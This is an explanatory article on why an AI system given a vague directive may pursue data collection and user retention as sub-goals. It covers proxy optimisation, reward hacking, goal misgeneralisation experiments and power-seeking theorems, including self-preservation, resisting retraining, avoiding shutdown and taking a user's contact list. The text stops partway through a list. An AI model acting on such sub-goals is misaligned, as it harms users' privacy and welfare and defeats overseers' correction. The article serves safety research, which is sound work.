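# Data collection and user retention as sub-goals of an AI system with a vague directive

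## What a vague directive is and how an AI system can act on one

People who build or use an AI system usually tell it in words what it is for. Some of these instructions are narrow ("translate this letter into French") and some are as broad as "help people live better". A system with a broad instruction still has to do something specific in each case. It may start to collect and store information about its users and act to keep them coming back, although nobody asked it to. AI safety researchers describe such behaviour as pursuing instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The subject draws on machine learning, decision theory (the mathematics of choice under uncertainty) and an older philosophical literature about how anyone acts on an aim that is not yet definite.

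### The assistant example

Suppose a company gives its conversational assistant one top-level instruction, to help people live better. A user writes to it late every evening and stays for an hour. The instruction could mean helping the user feel better from day to day, in which case the assistant should be good company for as long as the user likes. It could also mean helping them do better over the years in health, money and friendships, and then the assistant should say goodnight early and suggest calling a friend tomorrow.

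Suppose the people who wrote the instruction would, if asked, pick one of these readings as the one they meant. The assistant has no evidence either way, so each reading has a probability of one half. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, in arbitrary units, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. A compromise (half an hour of company, then a nudge towards bed) is worth 6 whichever reading is right.

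The instruction is the assistant's directive, which is the top-level objective that people state for a system in words. It is a vague directive because several different objectives fit it equally well, leaving unclear what counts as success. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, or sub-goal, for the sake of something else. If the assistant aims at the user's long-run health and asks about sleep in order to give better advice, then health is the final goal and learning about sleep is an instrumental goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets only because they wanted to go somewhere, so there is no need to assume they have a separate drive to buy tickets.

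A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, such as the number of evenings on which the user returns. Reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase, and developers can compute it from a proxy. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and "after eleven o'clock, suggest bed" could be part of one. The reward can differ from the directive, as when the directive is to help the user live better but the reward is based on return visits.

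On these definitions, the directive is vague, but the final goal need not be. Philosophers still disagree about whether a final goal can be vague. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it is rational to desire something vague for its own sake, and notes that on the orthodox view every proposition is precise, so there is nothing vague to desire. In practice, though, an AI system's policy settles whatever the directive leaves open, because the system does one particular thing in each situation.

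### Four defects that share one name

A directive can be vague in at least four ways, and each needs a different fix. "Help people live better and respect their wishes" is vague in all four.

The word "better" is unclear, as the two readings have shown. Defining it would help up to a point. In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, a paper on ethical principles in medicine, Furlan (2024) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument that rules in natural language always have an "open texture", so someone has to interpret them and judge how they apply. A stricter rule would still need interpreting, because it is also written in natural language. Furlan also cites Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which each attempt to define piety turns out too broad or too narrow.

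The directive also leaves out relevant considerations. If the user talks about her sister, the directive doesn't settle whether the assistant may store what it learns about the sister, because it mentions neither third parties nor privacy, and no definition of "better" would supply them. A drafter can add clauses, but Furlan defends the view that no finite set of rules can spell out every exception, because almost any feature of a case can change how much the other features matter. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who disagrees, replies that this shows only a limit on human drafting, not that no complete principle exists. On either view, people writing a directive can't expect to list every exception.

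A vague directive can also leave priorities unstated. Suppose the user wants to talk until three in the morning. It is clear enough what she wants and what would be good for her, but the directive does not rank the two. Furlan describes the same problem in the ethics of W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties, each of which always counts and none of which is absolute. When they conflict, the agent weighs them case by case, and critics object that the weighing rests on bare intuition. The usual alternative is a strict ranking, in which the agent satisfies the top principle completely before the next one has any influence. Either order looks bad here, because the assistant would talk until three every night if wishes came first and would override the user on trifles if welfare did.

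Finally, the directive has no stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* sets out the philosopher Candace Vogler's view that an intentional action is a series of steps towards a termination point. In the entry's example, a cook who obsessively goes on chopping nuts after the salad is ready is acting irrationally. A system told to "help people live better" never reaches such a point, because however well the user sleeps, she could sleep a little better, and the system might help her a little more if it had one more fact about her.

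People often pursue an open-ended aim only until the result is good enough, which philosophers and economists call satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives satisficing as a standard objection to the idea that rational agents must always maximise. But the directive sets no threshold for "good enough". This defect can also occur without the other three. For example, "Make the total number of hours our users sleep as large as possible" is exact about what to measure but has no stopping point. For data collection, this is probably the defect to watch, because it leaves no point at which the system has collected enough.

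### Three ways of filling the gap

Developers can give a vague directive like "live better" a specific meaning before the system has any users. Training requires a number, which the directive doesn't supply, so they choose something they can count, such as ratings or return visits, and train the policy to optimize it. In doing so, they decide what "better" means in practice, perhaps without noticing.

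Alternatively, the system settles on one interpretation while it works. Philosophers have described in some detail how people do this, though the idea has met resistance. *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver's review of Henry Richardson's book of the same name, lists the maxims that conflict with this idea, namely that people deliberate only about means and that reason is, in David Hume's phrase, the slave of the passions. On this view, people start reasoning only after the end is given.

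Many ends are too vague to reason from. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear what either requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Richardson, someone has to specify such ends before anyone can work out the means to them or use them to rank outcomes. Millgram (2008) gives an example in *Specificationism*. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis, which was meant to take each passenger to a chosen destination without changes or stops. That description was not definite enough for a supplier to bid on a part, so someone first had to finish deciding what to build.

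Kolnai took the most radical position, which *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes as the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found in Aristotle a distinction that matters a good deal for user retention. Something can be "toward the end" either as a means that brings about a settled result, as a cloak keeps off the cold, or as a constituent, whose existence already counts as part of achieving the end. If the assistant needs repeated conversations to improve a user's sleep, her nightly visits are a means, and so an instrumental goal. If company is itself part of living well, the visits are a constituent, and so part of the final goal. The assistant's behaviour might look identical in both cases.

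Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. As Furlan reports the definition, one norm specifies another when three conditions hold:

- whatever satisfies the new norm, read strictly, also satisfies the old one;
- the new norm adds substantive clauses, saying for instance what, when, how, by what means or for whom;
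- these clauses are relevant to the old norm and not extraneous riders.

"Help people live better by helping them keep regular hours, when they ask for it" plausibly counts as a specification. "Get people to come back every evening" fails the first condition, because a user can come back every evening and live worse. Unlike a specification, a proxy can go up while the directive goes unfulfilled. "Help people live better, and keep a record of everything they say" meets the first condition but fails the third, because the record is a separate addition. "Help people live better by means of a full record of their habits" is harder to rule out, because Richardson allows clauses about means. Data collection can therefore become part of an objective without looking like an addition.

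The weak point of the account is that one norm has many specifications. Furlan objects that its supporters have no worked-out method for comparing them, and doubts that a specification can both preserve the original norm and change its content, as Richardson wants. Early on, in his dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asked how anyone avoids specifying an end arbitrarily, given that a person's other ends bear on the choice and may conflict. He looked for an answer in Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom. In the assistant example, "better from day to day" and "better over the years" are both reasonable specifications of the directive, and the assistant cannot tell from Richardson's conditions which is worth 10 and which is worth 0.

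This account also describes only what a reasoner would have to do to act on a vague directive, and is not evidence that a trained model does it. A model might consistently act on one reading just because its training examples favored it. Examples alone don't settle which reading to follow either, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued about number series. The series 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, fits more than one rule for continuing it.

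The remaining possibility is to hedge, that is, to choose an action that does tolerably well on every reading. Decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If the assistant commits to one reading, it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

and the compromise gives 6 for certain, so hedging wins. More generally, if the assistant gives its favoured reading a probability *p*, committing is worth 10*p*, which beats the compromise only when *p* is above 0.6. An agent that cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average would hedge at higher values of *p* too.

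Hedging never earns the full 10, though. To get that reliably, the assistant would have to find out which reading is right before acting, which is one way an unclear objective gives a system a reason to gather data. The example simplifies this by assuming that somebody already has the right reading in mind, but Aramis shows that this may not be true. If the people behind a directive never decided what they meant, no amount of data about their past intentions will reveal it, and the system needs them to decide.

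### Two meanings of retention

Data retention means keeping data after its first use, and user retention is the share of users who come back. In an AI product the two may well reinforce each other, since a stored history can make the assistant more useful and returning users add to that history. But a system could pursue either one alone, just as a café can have loyal customers without keeping records on them.

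Data collection and user retention are not sub-goals of the system merely because they happen. Suppose the company stores every conversation for a year on its lawyers' advice. Storing them is not the assistant's sub-goal, because the servers would do it whatever the assistant did, and the assistant chooses no action to bring it about. Collecting data is a sub-goal if the assistant, unprompted, writes notes about the user to a file to improve the next day's advice, because it is then choosing an action in order to have the stored data.

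Training is a third case. If developers reward return visits, the assistant may learn to end each chat with a question that brings the user back, without ever working out that return visits are useful for anything. Arbital allows that an agent can either reason its way to a strategy or learn it through reinforcement of whatever happened to work. Its example of the second is human curiosity. An agent that only wanted paperclips would calculate how many paperclips each fact would help it make, whereas natural selection gave people a separate drive to find things out. If training gave an assistant a similar drive to gather data, data gathering would be a final goal rather than a sub-goal.

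When an assistant asks "How did you sleep?", the question might come from a script the company wrote, a habit that training rewarded, or an inference about what the assistant needs to know. A reader often can't identify the source from the transcript alone. The remedy depends on the source, because rewriting the script won't remove a habit learned in training.

### Precise objectives have sub-goals too

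The general argument that very different goals share the same useful means does not depend on the directive being vague. Arbital's stock examples are exact: make paperclips, make diamonds, keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. A capable agent with any of these goals would have a use for matter and energy, and the paperclip maker would want to learn whatever leads to more paperclips.

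Likewise, if the assistant's directive were "raise our users' average sleep to seven and a half hours by December", it would still have a reason to ask about sleep, store the answers, and keep users from leaving before December. These sub-goals are therefore not evidence that a system's directive was vague, and making the directive precise may not remove them.

An AI system with an exact objective can use facts about how to reach it. If the objective is vague, the system may also benefit from facts about the objective itself, such as what the people who wrote it meant or what this particular user counts as a better life. These facts are personal, and the system could often learn them only through long acquaintance with the person. A vague objective also leaves developers more choice in how to measure success, and they may pick return visits because those are easy to count.

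## How training replaces a vague directive with something measurable

Nobody can compute how much better a user lives, so developers train the system on something they can count. In the assistant example, the chain from directive to policy could run as follows:

1. The company states the directive, "help people live better".
2. The developers choose a measure. They ask users to rate each conversation from one to five.
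3. Few users bother to rate, so the developers train a second model to predict the rating that any reply would get. Its prediction is the reward.
4. Training makes replies with a high predicted rating more likely, and the result is the policy.

Errors can enter at steps 2 and 3. A user may dislike a conversation that did her good, and the second model may mispredict what she would have said about it.

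In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe several versions of this chain for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the predicted score while a penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge, and the judge's blind spots carry over into the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer. Wang and colleagues treat all of these as compression, because an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one can both get full marks, and they argue that training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They offer this account as a hypothesis to unify the known failures.

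Companies often put their intentions in a written document, which human or AI raters use to score the system's behavior. The document can be as vague as the directive. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an essay about the goals of a hypothetical advanced AI agent, gives the example of the rule "Always be honest", which leaves open whether a literally true but misleading answer is acceptable. If a loose reading makes it easier to finish tasks and please raters, as it may, training reinforces that reading, whatever the drafters meant. The same could happen to "live better". If users give higher ratings when the system keeps them company for an hour than when it says goodnight early, training reinforces the reading "better from day to day".

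### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lower limit. The system is given a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

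Suppose the user divides 12 units of time and attention among sleep, friends, and enjoyable conversations with the assistant. True value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on any one of them adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the conversations.

| Conversations, sleep, friends | Units used | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
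| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 10 | 5.16 |
| 11, 0.5, 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 4.73 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 6.00 |

The optimiser can move from (1, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 1) by using spare units, which raises true value from 3 to 5.16 without reducing anything else. After that, each extra unit of conversation must be taken from sleep or friends. At (10, 1, 1), a little more conversation increases true value at a rate of about 0.16 per unit, while a little less sleep reduces it by 0.5 per unit. The optimiser still makes the trade and ends at (12, 0, 0), where true value is down to 3.46. The proxy rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice that true value had started to fall.

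The user still ends up slightly better off than she started. If she had started at (4, 4, 4), the best available division, the same optimiser would have taken her from 6 to 3.46.

The loss of sleep and friends is an instance of a theorem. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit. If one were above its limit, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled. By the same argument, if the proxy leaves out privacy and reducing privacy raises the score even slightly, the system will keep reducing it until none is left.

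Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this outcome need not be bad. Square roots limit the damage, since having no sleep at all adds zero to the total rather than subtracting from it. Logarithms, however, fall without limit as an amount approaches zero. If they replace the square roots, the state (1, 1, 1) is worth 0 and (10, 1, 1) is worth 2.30, but (11.98, 0.01, 0.01) is worth −6.73. The optimiser can still raise the proxy slightly by going further, and the total now has no lower limit.

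Their second theorem gives the general conditions for unlimited loss. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of true value, a low enough lower limit on that attribute guarantees that full optimisation ends at or below that level, whichever algorithm is used. The square-root example fails the second condition because its amounts cannot fall below zero. Their own example is a content feed with four attributes, two of which are in the proxy. Whichever two the designers choose, true value rises at first but ends below its starting point.

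The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that everything people care about draws on the same limited resources, although in practice some things the proxy leaves out need no resources or improve along with it. The second is that the optimiser continues until it can't raise the proxy any further, but real training stops after a finite number of steps. An assistant whose training ended at (10, 1, 1) would have done its user a lot of good.

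### Can a good proxy be close enough?

Even if ratings go up when people's lives improve, they may stop being a good proxy once an AI system is trained to raise them. The usual argument for this is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally made the remark about monetary policy, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system raises its reward in a way that makes the real result worse, as in the move from (10, 1, 1) to (12, 0, 0).

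The pessimistic answer is nearly right as a claim about every possible policy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues about when a pair of reward functions is "unhackable", meaning that no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If the system may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives training nothing to optimise. Useful unhackable pairs exist for restricted sets of policies. The practical question is therefore whether training will reach policies that raise the proxy while lowering performance on the aim.

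Whether optimising a proxy harder still serves the goal depends on the proxy's errors, especially on how large the rare ones are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the measure as the goal plus an error, and represents harder optimisation by looking only at cases where the measure exceeds a higher and higher threshold. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves, with variances of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error. At high thresholds the expected goal is then about 80% of the threshold, so it keeps growing as the threshold rises. The paper calls this case benign because the goal still grows, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero.

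The objection fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, as with wealth compared with height. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good result. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. For one setting of the tail, once the threshold is high, making it ten times higher cuts the expected goal to about a hundredth of its value, so more optimisation does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results, in which optimisation stays useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

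Developers can rarely check which case they are in, because they observe only the measure, not the goal or the error separately. Even if the measure tracks the goal closely in ordinary conversations, that is weak evidence about extreme ones. The measure may also be less reliable at the extremes because, as Wang and colleagues note, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that hardly appeared in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends more on surface features. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that systems which change their surroundings, such as recommendation algorithms on social networks, might create heavy-tailed errors through feedback. An assistant that shapes its users' habits could plausibly do the same, though this is a conjecture.

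### One training record fits several goals

Even if the developers avoid all this and give the right reward in every training case, they still have not determined what the policy will pursue in new cases, because several goals can fit the same record of rewards. Say that in training the assistant always asked about sleep, then gave advice, then received a high rating. This record fits equally well with an assistant that aims to improve the user's sleep, to get high ratings, or to know as much as possible about the user's habits.

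*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

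In their account, a system is likely to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback. "Go right" is simpler than "find the coin". For an assistant, "ask another question" might be simpler than "find out what would help".

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe how Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, asked for information it did not need. They prompted it with ten example dialogues in which it had to evaluate an expression such as *j + o − 6* by first asking the user for the two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question first", and the model followed the second. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to the model only in the sense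 that its behaviour fits one. They do not claim that it represents a goal internally or wants anything.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised model that behaves like a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Reinforcement learning shifts all the weight to the policies with the highest training reward. If several policies tie, the one that started with the most weight extends its lead. So when several goals fit the reward equally well, an inclination the model had before this stage of training can determine which one it ends up with, and the reward does not constrain how the winning policy behaves outside training.

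The researchers then built a mixture of two policies into a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. One policy answered multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", and the other did the reverse. Training only on the questions labelled "A" raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on those labelled "B" from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were identical. Because the researchers had planted both policies, the experiment shows that training can select one over the other, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

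Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a less artificial test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models on four-option school mathematics questions where the correct answer was always A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. On test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% without the biased training. Some models still reasoned to the correct number but chose A anyway. An AI judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a mechanical check for the right number in the reasoning found it in 19%.

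The habit of choosing A spread to subjects outside mathematics, and retraining did not reliably remove it. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of general-knowledge questions. Mishra and colleagues then continued its training on shuffled mathematics questions, but in two of the runs the model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. They caution that this test had only 50 questions.

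Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted under the same reward. Size alone does not explain this, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not resist. All these models are also small by 2026 standards. "Choose A" may not be a goal, either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes shortcut policies (rules for what to do) from shortcut reward functions (wrong ideas of what to achieve). Choosing A looks more like a shortcut policy. The coin agent is better evidence of a wrong goal, because it steered around new obstacles to reach the wrong place.

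### How a sub-goal can become a final goal

An AI system can easily learn a sub-goal in place of the intended goal, because in training it regularly achieves the sub-goal just before the reward. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. When they reversed the ratio, the agent treated keys as valuable in themselves, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

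In that experiment, the reward was correct but the policy went wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains that the reward itself can also be wrong, by treating a means as an end. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. An assistant that learns only from her choices cannot tell which.

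The same ambiguity affects reward models. Developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. People consider both what happens in each clip and where it is leading, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people consider both when choosing between single steps, and the comparisons link all possible states, the learned reward ranks states by their future prospects. A state that only leads to something good then scores as if it were good in itself.

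Even a small mistake of this kind can be ruinous. Their example has an agent going round three states:

- a waiting state, worth 0 per step, which the agent leaves only rarely;
- a means, worth −1, where it may stay or move on;
- an end, worth a large amount, after which it has to go back to waiting.

Suppose the end is worth 20 and the agent gets out of the waiting state on one step in a hundred. Its best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.19 per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward for the means is +1, a twentieth of the learned reward for the end. Under the learned reward, staying at the means earns 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can get.

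This happens because the agent cannot return to the valuable state often but can easily repeat a step that leads there and is worth little in itself. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work. They point to an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

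Their hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder is closer to the assistant example. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts could credit each short success. Since the system gets no further reward once a cured patient leaves, the highest-scoring policy may be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The same problem arises in any service that users can leave once it has helped them. A similar mistake could affect data collection. If raters prefer replies that ask good questions because such questions lead to good advice, the learned reward may credit the asking itself.

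There is little direct evidence that language models treat sub-goals as final goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. However, it reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so the effect was weak. They also had not trained the model on these grids, and their instructions explained what keys were for, so it may have associated keys with puzzles.

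For more capable systems there are only forecasts. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent that usually benefited from learning things in training might develop a drive like curiosity, and might likewise come to accumulate resources for their own sake. He gave a 50% probability that proxies or widely useful sub-goals would feature prominently in the goals of his hypothetical agent, and two fellow forecasters gave 80% and 50%. For the goals in the developers' written specification, the same three forecasters gave 25%, 5% and 40%. The essay also gives the main counterargument, that an agent pursuing the intended goal would score well in training too, so it is not obvious why training should produce a substitute instead.

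## Why different objectives lead to the same sub-goals

Developers may not know which goal a trained system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. They may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because some sub-goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Stephen Omohundro (2008) made this argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Nick Bostrom (2012) restated it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom calls these shared sub-goals convergent instrumental goals.

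Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources, including computing power, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Bostrom's list has five items, which Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, sets out. If the assistant's final goal were the user's long-run health, they would apply to it like this:

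- **Self-preservation.** An assistant that the company has shut down can't improve anyone's sleep.
- **Goal preservation.** If the company retrained it to sell mattresses, it would do less for her health from then on.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** It would give better advice if it reasoned better.
- **Better technology.** A sleep tracker would tell it more than she remembers.
- **Resources.** With more computing time, it could check on her more often.

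Most of the sub-goals on the list would still make sense if the objective were her mood, or the number of paperclips in the world, instead of her health. The list doesn't explicitly mention data or returning users, though later writers add gathering information and keeping options open to the usual candidates for such sub-goals.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, sets out Bostrom's argument about resources as two premises and a conclusion:

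1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Most philosophers accept the first premise, which leaves the second to dispute. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because an agent can have a reason to do something and a better reason not to.

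Bostrom also claims that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If that is right, nobody can infer from a system's ability that its goals are sensible, and instrumental convergence may be the only basis for predicting what it will do.

The basic idea is older than AI safety. Sharadin compares it with John Rawls's "primary goods", the things a rational person would want whatever their idea of a good life is. Rawls used them to argue for principles of justice, while Bostrom reached a much gloomier conclusion with the same kind of reasoning.

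### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument about resources into a simple mathematical model. They divide the world into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows a plan with the highest total value.

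The agent may have a use for a region's resources even if it doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from such a region if two conditions hold. The extraction must yield at least as much as it uses up, and the extra resources must let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them.

The theorem still holds if the agent's objective depends slightly on the region. For example, suppose the assistant can achieve results worth 20 points without the user's contact list and 26 with it, and leaving the list alone adds at most 4 points. Since 26 is more than 20 + 4, every optimal plan takes the list. If leaving it alone could add up to 8 points, the theorem would no longer apply.

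Their toy example is a world made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent doesn't care about. The agent also interferes with a region it does care about, by burning 0s or turning them into 1s.

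Some critics of Omohundro replied that cooperation is useful for many goals too, so capable systems would trade with people rather than take from them. In this model, the agent trades only while trading gets it more than taking would.

### Power as average success over many goals

The model of regions assumes a lot about the environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves results for a broader class of environments, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. The reward function, which specifies these rewards, represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ.

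They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

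Part of their example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. Now compare three starting states:

| Starting state | What the agent can do | POWER | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Only stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Linked | Stay, or visit a side state that sends it straight back | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
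| Open | Stay, or move to a second state and remain there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

In the closed state, the agent gets that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. From the open state, it settles in whichever of two states has the higher reward, so it averages 2/3. The linked state's average falls between these because, when the side state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step and must return to where it started in between.

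These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function gave a reward of 1 in the closed state and 0 elsewhere, the closed state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove results about "most" reward functions, in a sense that doesn't depend on any particular distribution.

An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward comes to a fork. Going left leads to one permanent state, L. Going right leads to a choice between two permanent states, M and N. Any three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to L, M and N in six ways. The reward of 3 falls on L in two of these and on M or N in the other four, so going right is optimal in four of the six.

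Turner and colleagues call such reassignments permutations and compare counting them to a vote. "Most" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour going right as favour going left. The proof pairs each permutation in which L is strictly the best of the three with the one that swaps the rewards of L and M, in which going right is strictly best. Going left therefore never gets more votes than going right, and for some reward functions it gets fewer, because N is a further option on the right.

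The result applies to shutdown too. A switched-off agent stays in a single state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game *Pac-Man* where going left means immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

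Seeking power is not always optimal, however. In another of their examples, one route gives access to three final states and the other to only two of those three. With random rewards as before, the first route gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. It is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because in the other cases both routes reach the best final state and the second is more direct. An assistant that already knows what would help tonight may likewise do best to give its advice now instead of asking more questions.

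### Who is ignorant of the goal

The formula averages over many reward functions, but each agent knows its own reward function and picks the best plan for it before the average is taken. For example, an agent in the open state with rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 moves to the state with reward 0.8. The average over all such agents is 2/3. If they had to settle permanently in one state without knowing their rewards, the average would be only 1/2.

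In these theorems, an observer, such as a developer or a regulator, is uncertain which reward function the agent has. A vague directive adds to that uncertainty, but the theorems hold for precise directives too. They don't cover the additional reasons an agent could have to gather information if it is unsure of its own goal.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explicitly assumes that the agent is certain its goals won't change, and uses randomness only to represent an observer's ignorance of those goals. His agents can rank the final outcomes in any way, so they need not maximise a sum of rewards.

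In Tarsney's framework, an agent faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. A complete plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries available, and more power means a larger set. The agent always picks the available lottery with the highest expected utility.

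The observer's ignorance takes the form of a probability distribution over the agent's possible utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. A utility function is "randomly generated" if the distribution meets three conditions:

- **Symmetric.** Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so the observer has no grounds to think that the agent favours one outcome over another.
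- **Regular.** Every region of possible utility functions with some volume, however small, has a probability above zero.
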